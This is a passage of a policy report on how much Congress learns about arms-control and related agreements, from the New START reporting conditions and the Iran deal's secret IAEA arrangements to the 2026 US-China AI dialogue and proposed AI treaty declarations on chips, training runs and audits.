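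There is slightly more evidence about whether the classified material changed anyone's mind. Susan Collins of Maine, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, told the Senate on December 20 that classified briefings and the seven committee hearings she attended had fully covered verification and her other concerns (*Amendment No. 4904, as Modified*, Congressional Record, 2010). On December 3 she had written to Clinton that she still preferred START's inspections, but that the administration's explanations of the new ones had "helped to assuage my concerns". She did not say whether those explanations were classified. She told Clinton that she could not support the treaty until the issue of Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, which New START does not cover, was resolved. The administration answered her in an unclassified letter that she put on the record.

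Of these senators, only Bond said that classified intelligence had changed his position. He missed both the vote to end debate and the final vote.

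## The reporting duties the Senate attached to its consent

The intelligence estimate and the other secret papers from the summer of 2010 described Russian forces and American monitoring at the time, but the treaty was to last ten years. The resolution that 71 senators approved on December 22, 2010 therefore included conditions that required the President to keep the Senate informed.

The final text, in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation of Strategic* (2010), has 14 conditions, 3 understandings and 12 declarations. Some conditions required a one-time certification before the treaty took effect, for example that the United States would not have to give Russia telemetry from missile defense tests. Others created lasting duties, and the table lists the main ones.

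| Condition | When the President must act | Who receives the information | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Violations | On determining that Russia is violating the treaty, or acting against its purpose, so as to threaten US national security | The whole Senate | Consultation, then a report |
| 2. Monitoring | Before the treaty takes effect, then every year | The whole Senate | Certification; after the first year also a report, classified or unclassified |
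| 4. Breakout | Immediately on determining that Russia intends to break out | Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees | Notice, in no set form |
| 8. Joint commission | At least 15 days before certain meetings | Chairman and senior minority member of Foreign Relations | Consultation |
| 10. Implementation | By January 31 each year from 2012 | Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees | Report; the text does not mention classification |
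| 12. Short-range weapons | Within a year of the treaty taking effect, then every year | Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees | Report; the text does not mention classification |

Under these duties, senators would get regular reports on implementation only after they had consented, which was too late for a senator who felt uninformed on the day of the vote. Mike Enzi, a Republican from Wyoming, which has a nuclear missile base, said he could not fully consider the treaty without the complete negotiating record and still lacked specific information on how the administration would carry it out. He voted no. Senators could use the later reports to decide how much to spend on monitoring or whether to press a President to leave the treaty.

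### The yearly reports

Under condition 2, the President must certify every year that American satellites and other remote sensors, together with the treaty's own verification measures, are "sufficient to ensure effective monitoring" of Russia. The President must also certify that they are sufficient to give timely warning of any Russian preparation to break out of the treaty's limits. Each certification after the first comes with a report on how the United States will use its resources for collecting, processing and analyzing intelligence. The first of these reports had to include a long-term plan for monitoring the treaty, and each later one had to update it.

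No condition required the agencies to write a new National Intelligence Estimate, so the monitoring report was the closest thing to a yearly supplement. It was also the report most likely to be classified, because a useful account of satellite coverage could show Russia where to hide a missile. The drafters let the President classify it but addressed it to the whole Senate, so senators on every committee could claim a right to read it.

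Condition 2 allows the whole report to be classified and does not ask for a public summary, so it gives the public no right to see any of the report. Condition 6, which required a one-time report on conventional long-range weapons, allowed the President to add a classified annex, which implies that the main report would be unclassified.

The annual report under condition 10 must describe each side's reductions over the previous year and assess whether a strategic imbalance endangers the United States. It must also cover the exchange of missile test data, including whether either side encrypted the data or otherwise impeded its collection. Above all, the President must certify that Russia is complying or provide "a detailed discussion of any noncompliance".

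Another certification concerns how Russia takes weapons out of service. The treaty lets each country devise its own procedures for making a launcher or bomber unusable, and keep using a new procedure while the other side is still questioning it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's October report, *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation of Strategic* (2010), says that this flexibility would save money but that the Senate would have to watch it closely. The President must therefore certify each year that no such procedure has created ambiguities that could defeat the treaty's purpose, or list the doubtful cases and explain what the United States has done about them.

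Condition 10 thus requires a President who cannot certify to explain why. But under Condition 2, a President who concluded that American monitoring was no longer good enough would have no certificate to send, and he would not be required to send anything in its place. Senators would probably notice the missing certificate, but they would have to ask for the reasons.

In his September letter to the Foreign Relations Committee, John McCain had asked that the resolution include a slightly different requirement, an annual report from the President on "the level of national confidence in Russian compliance". Confidence can fall from high to moderate long before anyone can show a violation, so this report would have given senators earlier warning than a certification, which changes only when officials are ready to withhold it. Officials would probably have classified the report, though.

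### Duties that depend on a finding

Condition 1 applies when the President finds that Russia has violated the treaty, or acted against its purpose, in a way that threatens American security. He must then consult the Senate, urgently seek a meeting with Russia "at the highest diplomatic level", and afterwards send the Senate a report. The report must say whether staying in the treaty still serves American interests and how the United States will remedy the effects of Russia's actions.

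The duty arises only if the President judges that a violation threatens national security. The committee described the threshold as a violation "to such an extent as to threaten" American interests, and it did not expect Russia to cross it. It had taken this condition and the one on monitoring from the Senate's 1996 resolution on START II. That treaty never took effect, so no President had to carry out the earlier versions.

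Condition 4 is narrower and requires faster notice. If the President determines, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence, that Russia intends to break out of the treaty's limits, he must immediately inform the Senate Foreign Relations and Armed Services Committees, so that they can consider whether the United States should withdraw. The Foreign Relations Committee's commentary on the draft described a wider duty, under which the President would "immediately consult with the Senate". But the text the committee proposed, which the Senate adopted unchanged, requires him only to inform the two committees. It does not require him to inform the Intelligence Committee, although that committee oversees the agencies whose evidence he would be using.

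Condition 4 also depends on what Russia intends. Russia could spend years making the legal preparations that Christopher Bond had warned about, and the condition would not require the President to tell anyone unless he concluded that Russia meant to break out. Condition 2 covers Russian preparations, but it only requires him to certify that the United States would get timely warning of them.

Condition 8, which concerns the Bilateral Consultative Commission, has the smallest audience. The two governments can use the commission to change the treaty's protocol and annexes without another Senate vote, as long as the changes do not affect substantive rights or obligations. McCain thought this threatened the Senate's constitutional role and wanted the resolution to limit what the commission could do.

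Under the condition, the President must consult the chairman and the senior minority member of Foreign Relations at least 15 days before the commission considers proposals for new measures to make the treaty work better, or to decide whether it applies to a new kind of weapon. The consultation is about whether the change would be an amendment that needs the Senate's consent. The commentary had again described a broader role for the Senate, with consultation "with the committee" and the chance to "participate fully". In practice, two senators, one from each party, would judge whether the full Senate should vote.

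A group this small can respond quickly to a confidential proposal before American negotiators meet the Russians, and either of its two members can raise an alarm if the administration seems to be bypassing the Senate. But they could not easily explain the alarm if the proposal were classified, and other senators would have to rely on their judgment, much as they had relied on Bond and Feinstein in December. The resolution gave some protection against this on missile defense, the most disputed subject. One of its understandings declares that any new limit on missile defenses agreed through the commission would need the Senate's consent.

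### Briefings the Senate could only expect

The Senate used non-binding declarations to ask for most of its regular contact with officials. It "expects" the executive branch to offer the Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees at least four briefings a year on compliance. In these briefings, officials should tell senators before each joint commission meeting what the United States plans to raise, and within 30 days afterwards what the two sides raised. The Senate also expects at least two briefings a year on missile defense, including talks with Russia about it.

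Officials had assured the committee that they would provide these briefings, as earlier administrations had done after similar declarations. They had some reason to keep this promise, because breaking it would make the same senators less helpful on the next treaty or budget. But keeping it would not have required them to hand over documents, such as the missile defense paper that Jon Kyl was still seeking in June 2011.

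The provision on short-range nuclear weapons moved the other way, from a request to a duty. The committee's draft had only urged the President, in a declaration, to negotiate with Russia over these weapons. In September James Risch proposed a different declaration, and the committee rejected it by 12 votes to 7. By December the request had become binding condition 12. It required the President to certify that he would seek talks within a year of the treaty taking effect, and then to tell the two committees every year what he had done and why there was still no agreement.

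Neither committee was obliged to share what it received. The Foreign Relations Committee acknowledged this in a footnote and promised to pass the material to the National Security Working Group "to the extent possible". The President addressed the monitoring reports to the whole Senate, so a senator who sat on none of these bodies could count on seeing them. But that senator might have to ask a committee chairman for the annual compliance report if any of it was classified.

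### What the early hearings added

The Senate Armed Services Committee's subcommittee on strategic forces held the first hearing on implementation on May 4, 2011, three months after the treaty took effect. According to the committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2011), four senators attended, as did Madelyn Creedon, a lawyer on the committee's staff. Thirteen months later she testified to the Foreign Relations Committee as an assistant secretary of defense, so she had seen the reporting arrangement from both the Senate and the executive branch.

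The committee held that second hearing on June 21, 2012, as part of a bargain. John Kerry said that Bob Corker and Johnny Isakson, two of the Republicans who had voted for the treaty, had made a later review an important part of their support. Seven of the committee's 19 members attended, and Risch was the only one of them who had opposed the treaty. They had only 80 minutes because the Senate was voting that morning, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Implementation of the New START Treaty, and Related Matters* (2012).

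Rose Gottemoeller reported that each country had carried out all 18 inspections it was allowed in the first year. She also corrected the number of visits by American inspectors that Kerry had given in opening the hearing, from 23 to 25. American officials had seen Russia's new mobile missile, the RS-24, for the first time, at an exhibition held under the treaty. She said this had provided "a great amount of information", but did not say what they had learned. The joint commission had met three times and settled how to exchange missile test data, a question left over from the negotiations. The first exchange took place on April 6, 2012.

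Near the end, with a vote under way, Kerry questioned Gottemoeller in almost the exact words of the test in condition 1. He asked whether Russia was acting, or had acted, "in a manner that is inconsistent with the object and purpose of the treaty", and told her to answer yes or no. She said no, and added that Russia's conduct under the treaty had not threatened American security. Kerry then asked all three witnesses whether Russia had tried to exceed the limits in any militarily significant way, and each said no.

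The brief exchange filled a gap in the resolution. Condition 1 requires the President to report only if he finds a serious violation. Until then he can stay silent, and senators cannot tell whether officials have looked and found nothing or have put off deciding. Kerry got three named officials to say publicly that there was no violation, which made it harder for them to reveal later that they had already suspected one.

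Richard Lugar got much less when he asked in writing whether a unilateral cut in American weapons to well below the treaty's limits would change any key judgment in the intelligence estimate, the verification report or Robert Gates's 2010 letter about how the United States could respond to Russian cheating. The question was sensible because a smaller reserve of stored warheads might weaken the response that Gates had relied on, and by 2012 newspapers were reporting that the Obama administration might cut that far.

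The administration did not answer the question. It replied that it intended to pursue further reductions "in concert with Russia", a sentence that appears in the answers to four of Lugar's questions, and then described the treaty's verification measures. Officials may have thought the question hypothetical, since they said they were planning negotiated cuts, but they could have said so and then answered it in classified form. Lugar had written the committee's version of the resolution, but even he could not use it to find out whether the secret judgments of 2010 still held. None of the conditions required the administration to revisit them.

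### The report of January 2023

The State Department sent Congress the annual report under condition 10 on January 31, 2023, the day it was due, and published it. Korda (2023), in *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double*, quotes its main finding that, based on the information available at the end of 2022, the United States "cannot certify the Russian Federation to be in compliance" with the treaty.

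The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and started talks on resuming them in mid-2021, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends New START*. In August 2022 the United States gave notice that it intended to inspect a Russian site. Russia responded by using a treaty clause to temporarily exempt all its facilities from inspection, and complained that its own inspectors could not get proper access to American sites. In November it called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission in Egypt, and it later refused to set a new date, the Arms Control Association reported.

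The report due in January 2022 therefore covered a whole year without an inspection. Yet according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the United States said until 2023 that the treaty was holding up. This was not necessarily inconsistent, because both countries had agreed to pause inspections, so neither was breaking the treaty by not carrying them out. Condition 10 requires a report on whether Russia is complying, not on how much the United States can observe. American knowledge of Russian warheads could shrink for two years while the official finding on compliance stayed the same.

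The monitoring certification under condition 2 should have dealt with this. But its wording allowed a reassuring answer, because it refers to the verification activities "provided for" in the treaty, and the treaty still provided for inspections even when none were taking place. A careful senator would have wanted to know whether the certification depended on inspectors returning soon.

According to the magazine, the State Department judged in its 2023 report that Russia was probably under the limit of 1,550 warheads at the end of 2022, and that any excess earlier in the year had not been militarily significant. Without inspections, officials could no longer check the figures for individual missiles on site, so they must have relied mainly on Russia's declarations and American intelligence. Their judgment about military significance resembled Gates's reasoning in 2010, but they now needed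 it because they could not rule out that Russia had exceeded the limit.

Russia's refusal of inspections could also have triggered condition 1 if it threatened American security. The department's view that Russia was probably within the limit suggests that it did not. But condition 2 records the Senate's opinion that an inability to monitor Russian compliance "would constitute a threat to United States national security interests". A senator could have made a good argument from this that the President owed the Senate a consultation and a report on whether to stay in the treaty. The President could have rejected that argument, because the Senate had left the finding to him and had expressed its own view only as an opinion.

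Members of the House of Representatives also used the Senate's condition, though it gave them no rights. In a January 2023 letter published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023), they cited the annual report required by condition 10 and asked for something in addition to it. They objected to Russia's cancellation of the commission meeting and its refusal to restart inspections. Michael McCaul, the committee's Republican chairman, had written to the State Department about the same matter on January 23. When the report came out eight days later, he said it had "validated my concerns" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman McCaul on Russia's Failure to Comply With New START*, 2023). The condition names only two Senate committees, but because the department published its findings, any member of Congress could cite them without needing cleared staff or a visit to a secure room.

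### The last years

The duty to report continued after Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, because the treaty was still in force. Three more annual reports were due before it ended. Condition 10 still required details of each side's reductions, but Russia was no longer supplying the data. Any new figures for Russian forces would have had to come from American intelligence, which officials can publish much less freely than the treaty's totals.

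The treaty had lasted this long because President Joe Biden agreed to extend it. The Washington Times (2023) reported that he did so for five years shortly after he took office in January 2021, without asking Russia for changes. In one of its 2010 declarations, the Senate had said it expected the President to consult it before extending the treaty or withdrawing from it. The original ten-year term ended about two weeks after Biden's inauguration, which left little time to consult the Senate. He did not need a new vote, because the Senate had already consented to a treaty that allowed one extension.

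The treaty's extended term ran out in early February 2026, a few days after the final annual report, covering 2025, was due on January 31. A decision to withdraw would have required three months' notice to Russia, and the Senate expected to hear about it first. Expiry involved no decision that the resolution covered, so the President had no duty under it to consult the Senate before the limits on Russian forces lapsed.

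## Agreements that reach Congress without a treaty vote

The Senate could attach reporting duties to New START because the treaty needed a two-thirds vote, which the Democrats could not reach without Republican support. Senators had no legal right to most of what they obtained in 2010, but the administration needed their votes. Kerry put off the committee vote so that members could read the documents, and the administration summarized a negotiating record that it wanted to keep private. While Jon Kyl was still undecided, the administration also raised its ten-year spending plan for nuclear weapons laboratories and factories from about $80 billion to about $85 billion. Kyl later voted against the treaty.

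Most American agreements with other governments never go to a treaty vote. The President concludes them, and Congress is entitled only to what a statute gives it.

### Executive agreements and non-binding arrangements

An executive agreement binds the United States under international law, as a treaty does, but the President concludes it without the Senate's consent. The State Department recognizes three sources of authority for these agreements: an earlier treaty, a statute, and the President's own powers under Article II of the Constitution. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the department has cited statutes most often in its recent public reports, but it cited Article II alone for several agreements, including a security agreement with Ukraine.

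In a non-binding arrangement, governments make each other political promises. Breaking one may harm diplomatic relations but violates no legal obligation. In 2025 the United States told the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, that such arrangements offer "flexibility" and need few procedures.

| Form | Binding under international law? | Who approves it for the United States | What Congress is owed |
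|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Yes | The President, after two-thirds of the senators present consent | The text before the vote, and whatever else senators can bargain for |
| Executive agreement | Yes | The President, sometimes under a statute or an earlier treaty | The text after signature |
| Non-binding arrangement | No | The President | The text once it is final, if it is significant or a committee leader asks for it, with exceptions for defense and intelligence |

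### What the Case-Zablocki Act requires

The last column of the table depends mostly on the Case-Zablocki Act. Congress passed it in 1972 because it suspected that presidents were using executive agreements to get around the Senate. The original act gave the Secretary of State 60 days after an agreement took effect to send Congress the text, and it did not cover non-binding arrangements. Congress rewrote the act in December 2022, and the new rules took effect in September 2023.

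The current law, *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions* in the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary of State to report each month on what the United States signed or finalized the month before. An arrangement signed on October 1 might not be reported until the end of November, so Congress can still wait almost two months. But the deadline now depends on when an agreement is signed, so Congress may see a binding agreement before it takes effect.

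The Secretary must send the full text of the agreement and explain the legal authority for it. The text includes any annex, side letter or side agreement made "contemporaneously and in conjunction with" the main document, a phrase that must by law be read liberally. The chair or senior minority member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee or the House Foreign Affairs Committee can make a written request for any later implementing arrangement, and the Secretary then has 30 days to provide it.

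The act covers a non-binding arrangement if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on American foreign policy. The same four committee leaders can also bring an arrangement under the act by writing to the Secretary about it. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee used this power to request the arrangements for detaining people in El Salvador whom the United States had deported. The Secretary sent the diplomatic notes with his May report, so a member of the minority party got the text without having to win a vote.

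Classified agreements must go to Congress too. The Secretary reports in unclassified form but may add a classified annex. The State Department must normally publish an agreement's text on its website within about 120 days, but classified texts are exempt. The annex goes to the party leaders in both houses and to the two foreign affairs committees. The act does not mention the Armed Services or Intelligence committees, which would often be better placed to judge a secret military or technical arrangement. It also gives other senators no right to read the annex, whereas any senator could read the intelligence estimate on New START.

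The act's largest gap is that it excludes non-binding arrangements made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or an intelligence agency, even when a committee leader asks for them in writing. The Congressional Research Service reports that some legal scholars think this leaves out a considerable number of arrangements.

Congress also has few ways to enforce the act. The State Department struggled to meet the old 60-day deadline. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)*, in 1988 and 1989 and again from 2005 to 2007, Congress barred spending on executive agreements it received late, but it let both bans expire. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, was still recommending that the department report more promptly and completely.

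The publisher of *Lawfare*, an online magazine on national security law, has sued the department for publishing texts late or not at all. On August 31, 2026, a federal district court let most of the case proceed because the act gives the public a right to the information. That reasoning would not help anyone seeking a classified text, because the department has no duty to publish it.

Congress has learned little about non-binding arrangements from the explanations of legal authority. The department relied on the same general statement, that the President represents the nation in foreign affairs, in every explanation it had published through July 2026.

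### The Iran deal of 2015

In 2015 the act did not yet cover non-binding arrangements, and the Obama administration regarded the nuclear deal it was negotiating with Iran as a set of political commitments. Congress would therefore have had no right to the text under the act, so it wrote a separate law for the deal. The Senate passed that law 98 to 1. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, voted against it because he thought the Senate should vote on the deal as a treaty.

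The *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* gave the President five days after reaching an agreement to send it to Congress, "including all related materials and annexes", along with the Secretary of State's assessment of how well the United States could verify it. The assessment had to be unclassified, with a classified annex prepared in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence. The act's definition of an agreement covered political commitments as well as binding ones, along with side agreements, implementing materials and related agreements, past or future.

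The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Congressional Action in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran* explains that, while Congress reviewed the agreement, the President could not lift the sanctions that Congress had imposed on Iran. The review normally lasted 30 days, but 60 if the agreement arrived during the summer. Congress could pass a resolution of disapproval to keep the sanctions in place, but the President could veto it.

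The act gave Congress more documents than it would otherwise have received, but much less bargaining power than the Senate had over New START. A treaty fails if 34 of 100 senators oppose it, but blocking the Iran deal over a veto would take two-thirds of both houses, so the support of 34 senators would be enough to save it.

### The arrangements Congress could not read

Iran and six world powers concluded the deal in Vienna on July 14, 2015. The same day, Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs, signed a "roadmap" for settling old questions about whether Iran had worked on a nuclear weapon. The roadmap was public, but it referred to two secret arrangements. One concerned Parchin, a military site where the agency suspected that Iran had carried out explosive tests useful for a weapon. Cotton and Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman from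 Kansas, learned about the arrangements from IAEA officials in Vienna on July 17 and made their existence public four days later.

The administration sent Congress the deal, its annexes and the verification assessment on July 19. It did not send the two arrangements, which it said it did not have. Secretary of State John Kerry, who had steered New START through the Senate as chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had to explain this to his old committee. Officials argued that only Iran and the IAEA were parties to the arrangements. They added that the agency keeps such documents confidential for every country it inspects, and they offered to brief members on the contents in closed session.

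Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, came to Washington in early August and met senators privately. He declined to show them the arrangements, saying he had a legal duty to keep them confidential. Governments would be less willing to give inspectors sensitive information if they expected foreign politicians to see it. The rule also benefits the United States, which accepts some IAEA inspections of its civilian facilities.

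Critics argued that Congress had asked for side agreements and related agreements, whoever had signed them, and that the President had not delivered them. Some Republicans concluded that the review period had never begun and that he could not lift the sanctions. They also thought the missing papers mattered for verification, because the papers described how the IAEA would investigate Parchin. The Associated Press then published what it said was a draft of that arrangement, under which Iranians, not IAEA inspectors, would take the samples. Amano said such reports misrepresented the agency's methods, but in September Iranian technicians did take samples at Parchin without inspectors present. The agency said it had monitored the process closely enough to trust the results.

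The critics had the better reading of the statute, but the administration could not send papers it did not have. The briefing it promised had the same weakness as the 2010 summary of the New START negotiating record, because members would hear the contents from officials who wanted the deal to survive. It was also weaker than the summary because, in 2015, even a President who wanted to comply would have needed the agency's or Iran's cooperation. In 2010 the administration had the full record and could have released more if senators had pressed harder.

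The negotiators could perhaps have avoided this problem. Wendy Sherman, who led the American team, told senators that she had seen provisional versions of the arrangements. The United States might have insisted on keeping copies, or on Iran's consent to show them to Congress. Iran might have refused, and the IAEA would have disliked the precedent, but the United States needed to ask before July 14, when it agreed to lift sanctions.

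On September 10 the House voted 245 to 186 that the President had not complied with the act, but the vote had no legal effect. The same day, 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, two short of the 60 they needed. If the deal had been a treaty, its 42 supporters would have been 25 votes short of the 67 needed to approve it. Congress had not enacted a disapproval by the September 17 deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2015), and the deal took effect in October. In December the IAEA reported that Iran had run a coordinated program of weapons-related work before the end of 2003 and had continued some of it for several years. Congress could read the agency's conclusions but not the arrangements under which it had gathered part of the evidence.

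Congress can order the President to hand over everything he has, but it has no such power over an international agency. The rewritten Case-Zablocki Act doesn't change this. A committee chairman could argue that the Act's term "side agreement" covers a paper signed on the same day by other parties, but the Secretary of State could still send only what he had. This problem did not arise under New START because Russia gave its data directly to the American government. If governments sent confidential AI declarations to an international secretariat instead, the United States might never hold a copy of another country's declaration.

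### The Iran memorandum of 2026

The Iran review act is still in force, and the Trump administration tested it in June 2026 with an interim agreement to end the US war with Iran. Before any text was public, senators of both parties called for a review, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say*. John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, said he did not know enough about the deal to judge it. The White House gave Congress a copy of the agreement on June 18, the day after Trump signed it, according to The News International's *Text of interim US-Iran agreement sent to Congress* (2026).

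Congress received the memorandum within a day, but there was still a dispute over which law applied. The memorandum left Iran's nuclear program to later talks, and the administration called it a "framework" for a future agreement. Three senior House Democrats, Meeks, Smith and Himes, asked the Secretary of State in a letter when the administration would comply with the 2015 act. An essay in Small Wars Journal inferred that the administration thought the act did not apply, and pointed out that on June 22, four days after Congress received the text, the Treasury had issued a license pausing sanctions. The act would have required the President to wait 30 days.

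The State Department listed the memorandum under the Case-Zablocki Act as a non-binding instrument. That entitled Congress to the text but did not require anyone to wait for Congress's opinion.

### The AI arrangements of 2026

The United States and China announced an AI dialogue on September 25, 2026, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government issued its own statement the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both statements include plans to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The American text uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House said the next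 exchange would take place "by November 2026", and Beijing said it would be in November.

These differences are trivial, but they show that each government described the arrangement separately. Neither appears to have published a document that both signed, and nothing in the two statements suggests that either considers itself legally bound. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which makes a treaty unlikely for now. Two days before the announcement, seventeen Democratic senators urged him to seek more, including common rules for testing advanced systems and perhaps a mutual pause in developing them, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

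In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments also expected to share "best practices" for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). He did not say that either government would have to disclose anything about a particular model.

As of late November 2026, there appears to be no public report that Congress had received an agreement text for the dialogue or the incident channel, though a text may still exist. If officials finalized one in September, the State Department should have sent it to Congress in October but would have until late January 2027 to post it on its website. If the text was classified, the department would not have to publish it.

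The incident channel probably needs something in writing, at least to settle who contacts whom and by what means. When Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, they signed a memorandum with an annex on the line's cables and teleprinters. If American officials relied on Pentagon or intelligence authority for such a non-binding paper, the Case-Zablocki Act would not require them to report it. If they relied on the State Department's authority, the senior Democrat on Foreign Relations could demand the paper without any other senator's support. The seventeen senators could not demand it, even together, unless one of them held that post.

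The State Department has reported at least one other AI arrangement under the act, a non-binding multilateral "Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy," according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress should therefore have its text, even though the subject is military.

The terms of the latest understanding with China are less clear. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, neither government included this in a written statement after the talks. In China's published account of the meeting, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says more generally that AI should always remain under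 human control.

*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, in The Straits Times, quotes two descriptions Bessent gave of the understanding. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. An AI-controlled gun that shot down an incoming missile on its own would break the first rule but not the second. Senators could at least read the New START treaty when Clinton and Lavrov disagreed about missile defense in 2010.

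The Case-Zablocki Act requires officials to write down the substance of oral international agreements, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it has no similar clause for oral non-binding ones. Courts might infer that Congress did not mean to require a written record of those. Senators could ask Bessent what the two presidents said, but the act probably would not require anyone to give them a written account.

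Even a complete text would give Congress only the terms of an arrangement. The New START resolution also required yearly reports on what Russia was doing, but the Case-Zablocki Act does not require such reports. If China used the new channel to warn Washington about a serious AI accident, the act would not entitle any member of Congress to see the warning.

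## What AI declarations would contain, and which legislators see such information now

As of late November 2026, no treaty in force appears to require governments to tell each other what AI computing sites, training runs or models they have. The United States and China might use the incident channel they announced in September to warn each other after an accident, but neither has publicly promised the other an inventory.

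Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the most detailed draft of such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI thinks that AI far more capable than people would probably end in catastrophe. In the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that stops anyone from building such AI until it can be made safe, perhaps for decades. The researchers concede that the political will for this does not exist, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still describes the draft as an example.

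Other researchers have not proposed a particular treaty but have studied how states could check on each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), from the policy research organization RAND, divides verification into two parts. A state would have to show that its declared uses of AI chips are what it claims, and that it has no undeclared uses.

### Computing sites and chips

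Under the MIRI draft, each government would have 120 days to send an international technical body a register of its AI chip clusters. The register would cover every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would give each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

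New START's database was similar, listing site coordinates and a unique identifier for each missile. Scher and colleagues cite an older precedent, the classified agreement on coordinates that accompanied the 1991 START treaty.

Scher and colleagues also explain why a government might hesitate to hand over such a register. They want chips gathered in known places partly because those places would be easier to watch and, if a country broke the agreement, to disable. The register would therefore also be a list of targets. Military and intelligence agencies may also have clusters above the threshold that they use for work unrelated to AI. The draft would still make governments declare these clusters, but it allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues admit that other countries might find this unfair.

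Baker and colleagues consider rules only for "large-scale" activity, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. MIRI's threshold is more than a hundred times lower, so it would cover far more computing. RAND's researchers worry that a lower threshold would intrude on small computing clusters and even consumer hardware, while MIRI's researchers worry that small clusters could be combined for a dangerous project.

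### Training runs

A training run is the computation that produces or changes an AI model. Researchers measure its size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. The MIRI draft would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than the 3 × 10^24 that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The ban would start at 10^23 for further training of existing models. Governments would report any run above 10^22 before it began, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

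Other proposals set very different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, four of which would ban training above a fixed amount of computation. The thresholds for these bans range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Two of the four would also require licenses for runs above 10^25 FLOP.

Reports on training runs would reveal much more than a list of chips. Under the MIRI draft, they would include all the code and data, which may include trade secrets, medical records or classified material. Staff of the technical body would see the data under supervision, and inspectors could not take storage devices away. But the body could also ask for copies of the model during and after training, whereas New START inspectors did not need to take working missiles home. The copies would contain the model's weights, the numbers it learned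 in training, and anyone who stole the weights would have the model.

Under one clause, the technical body would share information about declared training runs with the United States and China to help them make their own checks. The American government would therefore hold information about Chinese runs, and Congress could ask for it. In 2015, by contrast, Congress could not get the Iran inspection arrangements because the administration said it had no copies.

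### Test results and safeguards

Baker and colleagues list several rules that states might adopt for the models themselves. States might have to disclose every advanced model, along with its training computation, its test results or both. They might also have to test models regularly for risks to international security and fix any serious problem before releasing a model widely. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests a lighter agreement, only to publish the results of tests that others can verify. The tests would run on chips with added hardware that can confirm what was computed.

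A high test score may itself be worth hiding. If a test shows that a model can break into well-defended computers, rivals learn that its weights are worth stealing. Militaries would have even more reason to keep scores secret.

Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests and security that protects a model's weights from theft. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which auditors would examine a developer's models, its information security and how the developer is run, once its training exceeded a set amount of computation. An audit report on information security would help spies, and a detailed account of a filter would help people get around it. Governments could declare that an audit took place and keep its findings confidential, but readers of the declaration would then have to trust the auditor.

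### Counting missiles and counting AI

A New START inspector could stand next to a missile and check how many warheads it carried. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm. For example, the INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried a different number of warheads. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation. The paper argues that there is no comparable way to detect harmful AI behavior before it happens.

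Of the things an AI declaration might list, chips are the most like missiles, because an inspector can count them and read their serial numbers. But there are far more chips than missiles, and nobody has a complete list. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest can probably be traced too, but about a million would still be unaccounted for. The buildings that house the chips are harder to find, and Epoch AI located sites holding only 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

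Small sites are hard to spot because they look like ordinary buildings.

| Size of site, in H100 chips | Power it draws | What is visible from outside | Chance of finding it if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of its size | Good, mainly from satellites |
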